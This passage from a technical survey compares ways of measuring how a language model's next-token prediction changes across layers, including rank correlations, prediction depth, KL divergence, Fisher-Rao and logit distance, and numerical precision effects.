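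The problem is worse in recent models. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026) studied six open models with vocabularies of 128,256 to 201,088 tokens, which make 8 to 20 billion pairs per model. Kendall's tau is still useful for short lists, such as the options of a multiple-choice question. For the full vocabulary, RBO is a better choice because, with φ = 0.9, all ranks below 50 have a combined weight of only 0.5%.

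### Prediction depth

Top tokens can also summarise a whole trajectory in one number. The *prediction depth* is the layer after which the top token stops changing:

depth = the smallest ℓ for which p_ℓ and all later predictions have the same top token as p_L

Other papers call this event saturation or settling. Belrose and colleagues took the idea from research on image classifiers and tested it on Pythia 12B, using 143 checkpoints from its training. Answers that became final late in training also tended to settle at late layers. The rank correlation was positive on all eleven tasks they report when they used the tuned lens, ranging from 0.16 to 0.66, but negative on two when they used the logit lens. On one of those two, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation was −0.340 with the logit lens and 0.585 with the tuned lens.

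Prediction depth depends on the lens as well as the model. *Darkness Visible* (2026) compared the top tokens from the logit lens and the tuned lens in a 12-layer model, using 204,800 tokens of text. At the sixth layer, the top token was the correct next token 8.6% of the time with the logit lens and 16.2% with the tuned lens. At the last layer, it was correct 39.0% of the time with both.

Tokens settle late in most current models. Hu generated text with six models and measured prediction depth with the logit lens. The share of tokens that settled in the last quarter of the layers ranged from 33% for Llama 3.1 8B to 85% for gpt-oss-20B, and it was over half in five of the six models. For gpt-oss-20B, the median depth was 87% of the way through the network. Llama's low figure may be partly due to repetition, since repeated text is easy to predict. In one run of 2,048 tokens, Llama fell into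 a loop and used only 45 distinct tokens.

A late change of top token is therefore ordinary, and prediction depth alone gives little information about the top tokens before it. Suppose one model's top tokens at four readings are "Paris", "Paris", "Paris" and "Lyon", and another's are "the", "a", "Rome" and "Lyon". Both have the same prediction depth, but only the first model had a stable top token before the change to "Lyon".

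### Do the top tokens settle in order?

*Looking Beyond the Top-1* (Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues, 2024) reports that after the top token stops changing, later layers settle the second-place token, then the third, and so on. The study applied the logit lens to GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, on 60,000 tokens of news text. For each position, it found the layer after which the top token stopped changing, and did the same for second to fifth place. It kept only positions where the top token had settled within the first 85% of the layers.

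On average, each place settled later than the one above it. Lioubashevski and colleagues measured how consistent this was with a strict version of Kendall's tau that counts ties as disagreements. The average was 0.187, higher than in any of 1,000 random shufflings, and tau was above zero at 67% of positions. Tau is (C − D)/(C + D), where C is the number of pairs that settled in strict order and D is the number that did not, so a value of 0.187 means that about 59% of pairs settled in strict order, which is a moderate tendency. The pattern also appeared in an image classifier (0.149) and a speech recogniser (0.210).

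The selection of positions favours this result for first place, because it removes top tokens that settle late but keeps runners-up that settle late. The selection cannot explain the order from second to fifth place.

Lioubashevski and colleagues argue that the model works through a series of separate tasks and flips an internal switch when each is done. To test this, they took a hidden state from a position where the top token had already settled and copied it into an earlier layer at another position. The top token at the second position then often settled immediately. However, they chose pairs of positions with the same final top token. The copied state therefore already ranked that token first, so we would expect it to settle immediately even without a switch.

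A simpler explanation is that, among many random scores with a bell-shaped distribution, the gaps between neighbouring scores are widest at the top and shrink roughly as 1/k at rank k. Small changes in later layers can then reorder the tokens ranked just below the top one without changing which token is first. This would also explain why the same tendency appeared, more weakly (0.082), in an untrained GPT2-XL with random weights.

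Later evidence is stronger for the top token settling early than for the order in which the other tokens settle. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal tracked the rankings of answer options across the layers of four models. In Qwen3-4B, on a test of common sense, the average rank of the option that finished first fell from 2.42 to 1.01 at layer 25 of 36, and its rank was more stable afterwards than those of the other options. When the model wrote out solutions to maths problems, its top token settled around the same layer, but the other tokens showed no clear pattern.

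They call layer 25 the model's "hard decision layer", meaning the layer with the largest fall in average rank. Every model has such a layer by definition, so the size of the fall is what matters. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average rank on the same test fell only to 1.52, so many questions were still undecided.

Hu proposes a longer sequence: the prediction concentrates on a few tokens, then the top token settles, then the runners-up settle. Hu measured the first two stages but took the third from Lioubashevski and colleagues, so the proposal does not independently confirm that the runners-up settle after the top token.

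### Agreement with the final top ten

The broadest recent data on top-k overlap come from research on early exit, which means stopping the computation at a middle layer to save time. This works only if that layer's prediction is already close to the final one. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (Wei, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares every layer with the last in eight models, on 100 prompts from each of four datasets. It uses the top-10 overlap and the cosine similarities of the hidden states and of the logits.

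In the older Llama2-7B, similarity to the final layer rose early and smoothly. In newer models such as Llama-3-8B and the Qwen models, it stayed low or moderate for most of the network and rose sharply near the end. So a low top-10 overlap in the middle layers is normal for the newer models.

The measures disagreed most on GPT-OSS-20B. Its logit similarity was high at nearly every layer, while its top-10 overlap fluctuated. Wei and colleagues conclude that the model's probabilities take shape early and that tokens with similar probabilities then keep changing rank. This is plausible and fits Hu's finding that the same model's top tokens settle very late. But Wei and colleagues' formula for cosine similarity does not centre the logits. A large component shared by all tokens' logits would raise the similarity without affecting the prediction, so the high values are weak evidence that the probabilities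 take shape early. In Qwen2-7B, by contrast, the top-10 lists came to overlap while the logit similarity was still low or even negative.

Wei and colleagues also tested which similarity measure best indicates when a model can stop early. They stopped Qwen3-8B at the first layer whose similarity to the final layer passed a threshold. On maths problems, using top-10 overlap preserved accuracy at every threshold they tried but skipped few layers. Using logit similarity skipped many layers at low thresholds but severely reduced accuracy. Top-10 overlap is therefore the more cautious test of whether a model has reached its final prediction.

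### Near ties and landslides

The main weakness of all these measures is that a ranking ignores how far apart the probabilities are. If a prediction moves from (0.41, 0.40, 0.19) to (0.40, 0.41, 0.19), the top token changes, although the total variation is only 0.01. Such a change between nearly equal tokens may be only noise from the lens or from rounding. A move from (0.99, 0.01) to (0.51, 0.49) shifts 0.48 of the probability but changes no ranks.

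The probabilities that rank-based measures discard can be informative. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to predict whether a model's answer to a trivia question was correct. The inputs included the rank of the output token at every layer, the entropy of each prediction and the log-probability of the output token. The most important inputs were the entropy and log-probability at the final layer. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ranks, because if a model always picks its most likely token, every output token has a final rank of 1, and that rank can't help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

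One remedy is to count a change of top token between two layers only if, at both layers, the top token's probability exceeds the second's by at least m. The probabilities of the old and new top tokens must then change by at least 2m in total, so the total variation distance between the two layers' predictions is at least m. With a margin of 0.2, every counted change moves at least 0.2 of the probability.

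Another remedy is to count only changes that last for several layers. Lioubashevski and colleagues used a minimum of seven layers when they examined the second-ranked token in cases where the top token was wrong. A token that had held second place for at least seven layers was the correct next token 32% of the time, compared with 17% for one that reached second place only in the last layer. Lasting changes seem to carry more information, but this rule misses reversals in the last few layers because too few layers remain to meet the minimum. A margin works at any depth, but it uses the probabilities that the ranking left out.

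## Which invariances single out a measure?

Some changes affect only how we describe a prediction, such as renumbering the vocabulary or listing "yes" as two tokens with different spellings. A good measure should arguably ignore them. Few measures remain if we require them to ignore enough such changes, and a theorem by Nikolai Chentsov leaves only one geometry, the one behind Fisher-Rao distance. However, the theorem covers only infinitesimal changes in the prediction, and layers often make large ones.

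### Relabelled tokens, shifted logits and new coordinates

Nearly all the measures have the simplest invariances. If two tokens swap probabilities in both predictions, every measure keeps its value except Wasserstein distance, which depends on which tokens are involved, and rank-based measures that break ties by token number.

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so it cannot affect a measure that takes only probabilities as input. It does affect the Euclidean distance between raw logits. For example, adding 1 to all of GPT-2's logits moves the logit vector by 224. Logit distance avoids this by first subtracting the mean from each set of logits.

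Hidden states can also change without affecting the output. If we multiply the normalised last hidden state by an invertible matrix and compensate in the unembedding matrix, every prediction stays the same, but the Euclidean distances between hidden states may be very different, so the predictions don't determine those distances. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato et al., 2026) restates a known converse. If two models make identical predictions on all inputs, their last hidden states differ only by such a matrix, provided that the hidden states and the unembedding vectors each span the whole space.

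Any measure that compares final predictions passes this test. Picozzi applied random invertible matrices to the hidden states of several models. Measures of similarity between the models' hidden states degraded steadily as the distortion increased, while the agreement between their predictions necessarily stayed constant to machine precision.

In the middle layers, a change of coordinates can still distort the logit lens's predictions, as in the earlier example of rotated hidden states. A tuned lens can correct for the change, but only after retraining.

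### Temperature

Temperature T divides all logits by T before the softmax. Only rank-based measures keep their value under this change. Logit distance is divided by T when both predictions use the same temperature, but a step three times as large as another stays three times as large.

Changing the temperature T can even reverse how the probability-based measures rank two steps by size. Suppose a model chooses between two answers. One step raises the answer log-odds from 0 to 1, and another raises them from 3 to 6. The first step is larger in total variation at T = 1 (0.231 against 0.045), but the second is larger at T = 4 (0.138 against 0.062).

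Ignoring temperature helps when a lens makes middle layers look too confident or not confident enough, since that error resembles a wrong temperature. But when there are only two possible answers, every sharpening step is a change of temperature, so a measure that ignores temperature completely cannot detect sharpening.

KL divergence and logit distance turn out to be two ends of one family indexed by temperature. For small changes to the logits, *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* derives the limit

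T² · KL → D / (2V) as T grows

where D is the squared logit distance and V the size of the vocabulary. High temperature makes all tokens nearly equally likely, and KL divergence then weights them equally, as logit distance always does.

### Merging tokens

Suppose a rule converts each token into some outcome, possibly at random, without using any information about which prediction the token came from. Merging "yes" and "Yes" is such a rule. The *data-processing inequality* states that no rule K of this kind can make two predictions easier to tell apart:

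D(Kp, Kq) ≤ D(p, q)

*A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* gives the inequality for KL divergence, total variation and the wider class of f-divergences. An f-divergence is the average of a convex function f of the ratio p(i)/q(i), weighted by q(i). JSD and H² are also f-divergences, and the Hellinger and Fisher-Rao distances satisfy the inequality because they are increasing functions of H².

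Merging two tokens cannot increase an f-divergence, because f is convex. The merged token's ratio is a weighted average of the two original ratios, and a convex function of an average is never more than the average of the function. If the two ratios are equal, the divergence stays the same.

Rankings break the inequality. Suppose one layer changes a prediction as follows:

| | "yes" | "Yes" | "no" | "yes" and "Yes" merged |
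|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| After | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The top token is "no" in both predictions, so comparing top tokens gives a distance of 0. Merging spellings changes the top answer from "yes" in the earlier prediction to "no" in the later one, which raises the distance to 1. Merging leaves total variation at 0.38 and lowers KL divergence, with the earlier prediction as its first argument, from 0.420 to 0.347. Studies that compare top answers therefore need to merge spellings before ranking the answers.

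The Euclidean distance between probability vectors also violates the inequality. In the earlier example of two predictions spread over opposite halves of the vocabulary, merging each half into one token raises the distance from 0.009 to 1.41.

Logit distance fails in a different way, because splitting an answer can increase it, although merging answers never does. A step from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.2) has a logit distance of 0.98, but this rises to 1.13 if the first answer has two equally common spellings. The KL divergence is 0.223 in both cases. Logit distance thus depends partly on how finely the tokenizer happens to divide each answer.

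Picozzi used merging to compare models with different tokenizers. He converted each next-token prediction into a distribution over the first byte of the remaining text, so that all the models had the same set of outcomes. As the inequality requires, this made no pair of predictions easier to tell apart. The models' agreement about which contexts have similar predictions rose only from 0.90 to 0.91, so it did not depend on how they divide text into tokens.

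The predictions for two prompts can grow more different with depth, as they did in the late layers of the models in *When Truth Is Overridden*. The data-processing inequality doesn't rule this out, because a layer transforms a hidden state rather than drawing a token from p_ℓ and converting it into another token.

### Chentsov's theorem

The inequality also covers splitting a token into several spellings in fixed proportions, and merging the spellings reverses the split. Neither operation can increase the distance, so splitting must leave it unchanged. *The Fisher metric as a metric on the cotangent bundle* (2023) calls such reversible operations *Markov embeddings*.

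Chentsov applied this requirement to Riemannian metrics. A Riemannian metric assigns lengths and angles to infinitesimal changes through an inner product, which may vary from one prediction to the next. (A Riemannian metric is therefore not itself a distance between two predictions, although it gives one through the length of the shortest path.) In the form that Picozzi gives, the theorem is:

*Up to a positive constant factor, the Fisher metric g_p(u, v) = Σ_i u_i·v_i / p_i is the only family of Riemannian metrics, defined on the strictly positive distributions over n outcomes for every n ≥ 2, that is invariant under all Markov embeddings.*

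Here u and v are small changes to p whose entries sum to zero. The squared length of a change dp is

ds² = Σ_i dp_i² / p_i

A small example shows where the division by p_i comes from. Suppose p is (2/3, 1/3) and a tiny amount u of probability moves from the second token to the first. Splitting the first token into two equal halves makes the prediction uniform over three tokens and the change (u/2, u/2, −u). At a uniform prediction, symmetry forces the squared length to be a constant times the sum of squares, which is 1.5u² here. Splitting a uniform prediction further shows that the constant must grow in proportion to the number of tokens, so for three tokens it is 3, up to an overall scale. Since splitting leaves the length unchanged, the original squared length is 4.5u², which matches the formula's u²/(2/3) + u²/(1/3). The same argument works for any prediction with rational probabilities,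 and continuity extends it to all others.

Language models mostly meet the theorem's conditions. Dowty (2017), in *Chentsov's theorem for exponential families*, notes that the original version applies only to finite sets of outcomes, which is enough for a vocabulary. All probabilities must also be positive (*The uniqueness of the Fisher metric as information metric*, 2013). A softmax guarantees this in exact arithmetic, but a study that keeps only the top few tokens sets the other probabilities to zero.

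The theorem also assumes that a single rule defines the metric for vocabularies of every size. The only Markov embeddings that keep a vocabulary's size are relabellings, and many metrics are invariant under those, including the one behind logit distance. That metric is ruled out only when we also require invariance under splitting tokens.

The theorem does not prove that Fisher-Rao distance is the right measure for a large step. KL divergence, JSD, Hellinger distance and total variation are also unchanged by Markov embeddings. The theorem does not apply to the first three because they are not Riemannian metrics. It excludes total variation because its local form, ½·Σ|dp_i|, does not come from an inner product, but someone who cares about how much probability moves has no reason to require one. The theorem also does not show that a measure should ignore splits, although this is clearly desirable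 for questions with several spellings of an answer.

### Where the measures agree and where they part

For small steps, most of the measures reduce to the Fisher metric:

- KL(p‖q) ≈ KL(q‖p) ≈ ½·ds²
- JSD ≈ H² ≈ ⅛·ds²
- Fisher-Rao distance ≈ ds

*Linear Bounds between Contraction Coefficients for f-Divergences* (2015) shows that if f has a second derivative at 1, the divergence of a small step is about ½·f″(1)·ds². For KL divergence, f″(1) is 1. For JSD it is ¼, calculated from the formula in *On f-Divergences* (2018). Total variation uses f(t) = ½·|t − 1|, which has a corner at t = 1 and so no second derivative there. Doubling a small step therefore doubles its total variation but roughly quadruples its KL divergence, JSD and H².

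This agreement weakens as steps grow, so the choice of measure still matters for larger steps. *Properties of f-divergences and f-GAN training* (2020) stresses that divergences that are almost identical for nearby distributions may behave very differently for distant ones. The earlier step from p = (0.5, 0.5) to q = (0.1, 0.9) has a Fisher-Rao distance of 0.927. The table compares the true values for this step with those the small-step formulas give when ds = 0.927.

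| Measure | Small-step formula | True value |
|---|---|---|
| KL(p‖q) | 0.430 | 0.511 |
| KL(q‖p) | 0.430 | 0.368 |
| JSD | 0.107 | 0.102 |
| H² | 0.107 | 0.106 |

Even for this moderate step, the two orders of KL divergence differ by more than a third, although both have the same small-step formula.

### Splitting one step into several

A network could make the same change to its prediction in one layer or over ten. If the prediction follows the shortest arc, the total Fisher-Rao length of the change is the same either way.

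KL divergence behaves differently because it grows with the square of a small step. If we cut a smooth step of length d into n equal parts, each part has a KL divergence of about ½·(d/n)², so the parts sum to about d²/(2n). *Differentiable Annealed Importance Sampling Minimizes The Symmetrized Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2024) derives a more precise sum for a path from p to q that is a straight line in log-probabilities. Over n equal steps, the sum is 1/n times the average of KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p), plus a correction that shrinks faster than 1/n.

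Suppose a network with 32 layers and another with 64 both move smoothly from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.1, 0.9) in this way. Their summed KL divergences are 0.0138 and 0.0069, so the deeper model appears to change its prediction half as much, and its average per layer is a quarter of the shallower model's. The Fisher-Rao length is 0.927 for both. The same problem can arise within one model, because a transformer layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Reading the prediction after each part instead of after each layer can roughly halve the summed KL divergence without changing the model.

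Multiplying the sum by n corrects for depth only if the steps are about equal. If a single layer makes the entire change, adding layers that do nothing leaves the sum unchanged but increases n, so the product would make the deeper model appear to move more. In general, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives n·Σd_i² ≥ (Σd_i)², where d_i is the length of step i. *Far-from-Equilibrium Measurements of Thermodynamic Length* (2008) uses the continuous form of this inequality in physics, where a system driven from one state to another also traces a path through probability distributions.

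Physicists also have a remedy for the JSD. *Measuring thermodynamic length* (Crooks, 2007) connects path length under the Fisher metric with the JSD, and *Estimating equilibrium ensemble averages using multiple time slices from driven nonequilibrium processes* (2010) describes a "Jensen-Shannon length" that never exceeds the Fisher length and approaches it as the steps shrink. Since JSD is about ⅛·ds², this length is the sum of √(8·JSD) over the steps. Going from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.1, 0.9) gives 0.902 in one step and 0.919 in two, approaching 0.927. Researchers can therefore still recover a sensible path length if they saved the JSD of every step, but not if they saved only the sum.

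### Path length compared with end-to-end distance

Path length alone does not distinguish a long direct route from a detour. Dividing it by the distance between the two ends does:

R = Σ_ℓ d(p_ℓ, p_ℓ+1) / d(p_first, p_L)

If d is a metric, R is at least 1 by the triangle inequality, and it equals 1 when the prediction takes a shortest path. If KL divergence replaces d, R can be less than 1. For example, it is 0.46 for the earlier two-step route from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.1, 0.9).

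In the earlier question with a user's wrong opinion, the probability of the correct answer goes from 0.50 to 0.90, stays there, and then falls to 0.20. The Fisher-Rao steps are 0.927, 0 and 1.571, and the end-to-end distance is 0.644, so R is 3.9. With total variation, R is 3.7. On the plain question, where the probability only rises, R is 1 for both measures. If a prediction goes from 0.50 to 0.90 and back to 0.50, the end-to-end distance is zero and R is undefined, so it is safer to report the path length and the end-to-end distance alongside R.

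*The Information Geometry of Representation Formation* (2026) calls this ratio *tortuosity* and uses it to track a model's representations during training. *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures* (2025) and *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) apply it across layers, but to hidden states. The second paper also measures how sharply the path turns at each layer, which shows where a detour happens. Both use Euclidean distances between hidden states, so a change of coordinates that doesn't affect the output could change their ratios.

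Noise in the lens also inflates R. Suppose the true probability of an answer rises steadily from 0.50 to 0.90 over 32 steps, but the lens's readings alternate between 0.02 too high and 0.02 too low. The changes between successive readings add up to 1.28 in total variation, while the net change is 0.40, so R is 3.2. That is almost as high as for the genuine reversal above, even though the true probability never fell.

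Path length depends on how often one takes a reading, so *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation* retests each claim about paths with fewer checkpoints. One can do the same with layers. In the noisy example, using every second reading lowers R to 1. A real rise and fall over many layers would keep most of its length. The check is less reliable for a brief detour, which may fall entirely between the remaining readings.

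### Carrying the Fisher metric back to hidden states

All of these path lengths depend on a lens. One way to avoid the lens is to measure a change in a hidden state by its effect on the model's real output. If δh is a small change to the hidden state at layer ℓ, the final prediction changes by

KL ≈ ½·δhᵀ·G·δh, with G = Jᵀ·H·J

The matrix J describes how a small change at layer ℓ alters the last hidden state through the real remaining layers. H is the covariance of the tokens' unembedding vectors, weighted by the final prediction, and it converts a change in the last hidden state into a change in probabilities. G is the *pullback Fisher metric*. If we change the coordinates of the hidden state, J changes in a way that cancels the effect, so the result stays the same.

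The approximation works well for small changes but is less accurate for larger ones. Picozzi tested it in 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, and the ratio of measured to predicted KL divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. He also used the metric to predict how much less a Fisher-based edit would disturb unrelated outputs than a Euclidean edit would. The measured advantage was 92% of the predicted advantage for the smallest edits and 76% for edits ten times as large, the largest he tested.

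*Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) used the metric to find directions in which changing the hidden state affects the prediction and directions in which it barely does. It then compared changes of equal Euclidean length in both. At almost every layer, the KL divergence between the original and changed outputs was orders of magnitude larger for the first kind of direction, and the gap usually widened towards the last layers. This is a strong argument against using hidden-state distances to measure a layer's effect, because a layer can move the hidden state a long way and have almost no effect on the prediction.

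Steering methods, which add a vector to a hidden state to change the model's behaviour, provide a more practical test. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used the pullback metric to change a verb's form while disturbing other predictions as little as possible. Using a Euclidean metric to produce the same change raised the median KL divergence on unrelated tokens by a factor of 1.3 on GPT-2 Small, 1.8 on Llama-3-8B and 2.5 on Qwen3-8B. The Fisher metric approximates KL divergence, so this result shows that the approximation is useful for steering, but it is not independent evidence that KL divergence is the right measure of disturbance.

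The pullback metric also differs from a lens in that it measures how sensitive the *final* prediction is to a small change at layer ℓ. It gives no distribution p_ℓ, so it cannot show that a different answer was more probable at a middle layer.

### Is Fisher-Rao the natural geometry of model outputs?

Picozzi makes the fullest case for the Fisher-Rao distance. His theoretical argument rests on Chentsov's theorem, and his main experiment compares ten models of different designs, including some that are not transformers. For each model, he ranked pairs of contexts by the Fisher-Rao distance between their predictions. The average rank correlation between models was 0.88. When he ranked the same pairs by the distance between hidden states, the average was 0.62 for middle layers and 0.61 for the last layer. At least 98% of the agreement between the prediction-based rankings remained after he controlled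 for similar spelling or for simple word statistics.

This is good evidence that models agree more in their predictions than in their hidden states, which supports measuring predictions. But it gives no reason to prefer Fisher-Rao to Hellinger distance. The correlations use only the order of the distances, which is the same for both, so Hellinger distance would also give exactly 0.88. JSD would probably come very close. The choice among these distances still depends on whether one wants lengths that add up.

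Picozzi also acknowledges that no measure in the family can describe how probability moves between separate sets of tokens, such as from "Paris" to "Tokyo". That would require a distance between tokens, which brings back the difficulties of Wasserstein distance.

### The case for logit distance

Nielsen and colleagues argue for a different geometry, based on when two models with similar predictions must also have similar hidden states, up to an invertible matrix. Two models can be arbitrarily close in KL divergence even though no invertible matrix brings their hidden states close, because large logit differences among very unlikely tokens add almost nothing to the divergence. Logit distance counts those differences in full, and they prove that a small enough logit distance guarantees similar hidden states.

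The two measures constrain each other only weakly in one direction. Squared logit distance is always at least 2·KL. In the other direction, if neither model gives any token a probability below τ (with τ under 1/3),

squared logit distance ≤ (4·log²τ / τ) · KL

For GPT-2's vocabulary, τ cannot exceed 1/50,257, so the factor is more than 23 million. Nielsen and colleagues show that the dependence on τ is nearly the best possible and that JSD does no better.

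They also trained small "student" models on synthetic data and images to imitate a larger model's outputs. Students that matched its logits were better than students trained with KL divergence at preserving concepts that a simple linear classifier could read from the hidden states. The experiments did not include language models.

Unlike Fisher-Rao distance, logit distance also stays the same if we add the same vector to the logits of both predictions, because the vector cancels. This invariance is an advantage when a lens makes the same additive error in the logits for two prompts. The error would not affect the logit distance between the two predictions, but it could enlarge or hide their difference under any of the probability-based measures.

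Both advantages concern what a hidden state contains or how the lens reads it, so they do not make logit distance a good measure of how much a prediction changed. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* shows that, for a small change, squared logit distance and KL divergence are both weighted sums, over pairs of tokens, of the squared change in the pair's log-odds. Squared logit distance gives every pair the weight 1/V, while KL divergence gives the pair i, j the weight ½·p(i)·p(j), so a pair contributes much to KL divergence only if both tokens are plausible.

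The difference is large in practice. In ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families, the paper altered the last hidden state along the 5% of directions that the unembedding matrix amplifies least. These changes moved the logits less than random changes of the same length, but on average they changed the prediction several times as much in KL divergence. They also changed the loss on the real next token several times as much, a check that doesn't assume KL divergence is the right standard. In a compression test, removing the least amplified directions from the unembedding matrix moved the logits less than removing random ones in almost every model, but increased the loss more in all ten.

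## What happens when the model is nearly certain?

Language models are nearly certain about many of the tokens they write. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B produced while reasoning through competition maths problems. About half of the predictions (50.64%) had an entropy below 0.01, so the top token had a probability of at least 99.8%. These tokens were often the ends of words, or pieces of code and formulas. The distance measures give very different results in this range because they treat changes in very small probabilities so differently.

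### Steps with the same total variation

Suppose that only two tokens are possible. The table shows three steps, each of which raises the probability of the top token.

| Top token's probability | Total variation | Fisher-Rao | KL(before‖after) | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 51% | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.0002 | 0.04 |
| 99% to 99.99% | 0.0099 | 0.180 | 0.036 | 4.6 |
| 99.99% to 99.9999% | 0.000099 | 0.018 | 0.00036 | 4.6 |

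A rise in a token's probability from 50% to 51% has almost the same total variation as a rise from 99% to 99.99%, since each changes about one sampled token in 100. But the second rise cuts the rival token from one token in 100 to one in 10,000, while the first leaves it almost as common as before. The second rise is 9 times as large as the first in Fisher-Rao distance, 115 times in log-odds and about 180 times in KL divergence.

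The pattern comes from the factor 1/p in the Fisher metric, the local geometry that Chentsov's theorem singles out. With two tokens, a small change dp in the top token's probability p has the squared length

ds² = dp²/p + dp²/(1 − p) = dp² / (p·(1 − p))

When a layer changes a probability p by a small amount dp, the length of the step is 2·dp at p = 50%, about 10·dp at 99%, and 100·dp at 99.99%. The length grows because the rival's probability becomes so small. KL divergence is about half the squared length for small steps, so it grows too. The log-odds are even more sensitive. They change by dp/(p·(1 − p)), which is 4·dp at 50% and about 10,000·dp at 99.99%.

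When the model's probability rises from 99.99% to 99.9999%, the log-odds change by as much as before, while every other measure shrinks. If the rival's probability falls from a small value ε to ε/100, the total variation is about 0.99·ε, KL(before‖after) is about 3.6·ε and the Fisher-Rao distance is about 1.8·√ε. The log-odds change by 4.6 however small ε is. If a model keeps multiplying its odds by 100, its changes therefore seem to get smaller on every measure except the log-odds.

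The same relation means that adding the same amount to a logit can change the probability by very different amounts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to experiments that copy internal states from one run of a model into another, notes that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 or by 40 percentage points. The rise is 38 points if the probability starts at 50%, and less than 1 point if it starts at 99%. The guide generally recommends continuous measures such as the difference between two answers' logits, which equals the answer log-odds.

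*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) argues that measuring effects in probability can miss components with a negative effect. If the correct answer already has a probability of 0.1%, a component can lower it by at most 0.1 percentage points, even if it lowers the answer's logit by 10.

### The two orders of KL divergence when an answer is suppressed

Suppose one answer has a probability of 0.6 and the only other answer has 0.4. Later layers reduce the first answer's probability to ε and raise the second's to 1 − ε.

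| Measure | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| KL(before‖after) | 3.47 | 7.62 |
| KL(after‖before) | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| JSD | 0.271 | 0.274 |
| Total variation | 0.599 | 0.600 |
| Fisher-Rao | 1.71 | 1.77 |
| Change in log-odds | 7.3 | 14.2 |

When a layer lowers an answer's probability from 0.6 to ε, that answer contributes 0.6·log(0.6/ε) to KL(before‖after). The weight stays at 0.6 while the logarithm grows, so the divergence increases without limit as ε approaches zero. In KL(after‖before), the same answer contributes ε·log(ε/0.6), which is close to zero. Nearly all of that divergence comes from the other answer, whose rise from 0.4 to almost 1 contributes about log(1/0.4) = 0.916.

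The usual distance to the final prediction, KL(p_L‖p_ℓ), has the form KL(after‖before) because it weights each token by its final probability. When the final prediction is nearly certain, this divergence is approximately −log p_ℓ(a), where a is the final answer, so it depends only on how probable that answer was at layer ℓ. In the example, it would be 0.92 whether a single other answer had the remaining 0.6 at that layer or 600 unlikely tokens had 0.001 each.

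Experiments that alter a model customarily use an order that has the opposite effect. To find out which directions in a hidden state matter, Belrose and colleagues erased one direction at a time and computed KL(original output‖altered output). If an erasure suppresses an answer, this value can grow without limit. Both conventions put the model's ordinary output first, but that output is the later prediction when we compare layers and the earlier one when we compare a model before and after an edit. One study can therefore use both orders, as Belrose and colleagues do, and a suppressed answer would affect the two sets of values very differently.

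Adding the two orders makes the result symmetric, but the sum can still grow without limit. It is 4.38 for ε = 0.001 and 8.53 for ε = 0.000001. Li and colleagues reject this option because it has no upper limit.

### Improbable tokens, rounding and smoothing

KL(p_ℓ‖p_L) registers suppression well, but it also counts changes to thousands of tokens that the model was unlikely to write. Suppose a middle layer gives its top token a probability of 0.90 and spreads the other 0.10 evenly over 10,000 tokens, and the remaining layers then cut the probability of each of those 10,000 by a factor of a million. The model has only become more certain of the same token, but KL(p_ℓ‖p_L) is 1.29, which is more than the 1.15 for the earlier example of a correct answer that falls from 0.90 to 0.20. KL(p_L‖p_ℓ) is 0.11 for this sharpening and 1.36 for the fall, which is a good argument for the usual order.

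This problem is worse for logit distance. If the logits of 50,000 improbable tokens each shift at random by about 0.1, the logit distance is about 22. If the probabilities of two answers change from 99.3% and 0.7% to 0.7% and 99.3%, the distance is only 7.1. Belrose and colleagues avoided this problem when they tested whether an edit to a hidden state moved the tuned lens and the model's output in the same direction. They compared changes in log-probability but weighted each token by its final probability to reduce the influence of rare tokens.

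Rounding produces shifts of this kind, and larger ones. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) compared two mathematically equivalent ways of computing attention. In 32-bit arithmetic, they agreed to within 0.0001 on every logit. In bfloat16, the largest logit difference averaged 2.08, and the top token changed on 8.0% of prompts. A shift of 2.08 multiplies a token's odds by 8. For a token with a probability of one in a million, that hardly affects total variation, but it is a big change in log-odds. A top token that leads by several logits usually stays on top despite such errors, but its lead doesn't make the log-odds more precise.

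The number format also limits how finely a study can measure small differences. In *Geometric Properties of the Voronoi Tessellation in Latent Semantic Manifolds*, Brett (2026) computed the gap between the top two logits at 256,577 positions of text in Qwen3.5-4B-Base. With bfloat16 logits, the gaps took only 223 different values. When Brett converted the last hidden state and the unembedding matrix to 32-bit numbers before multiplying them, the gaps took 238,399 different values. This conversion is easy, but it doesn't undo the rounding in earlier layers, so the extra digits are not necessarily accurate.

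Probabilities near 1 need particular care. The bfloat16 numbers just below 1 are 0.0039 apart, so 99.99% and 99.9999% both become exactly 1, and the log-odds become infinite if we compute them from that number. In float16, another common 16-bit format, any probability below about 3 × 10⁻⁸ becomes exactly zero, which can make KL divergence infinite. Both problems disappear if we take log-probabilities directly from 32-bit logits:

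log p(i) = z_i − log Σ_j exp(z_j)

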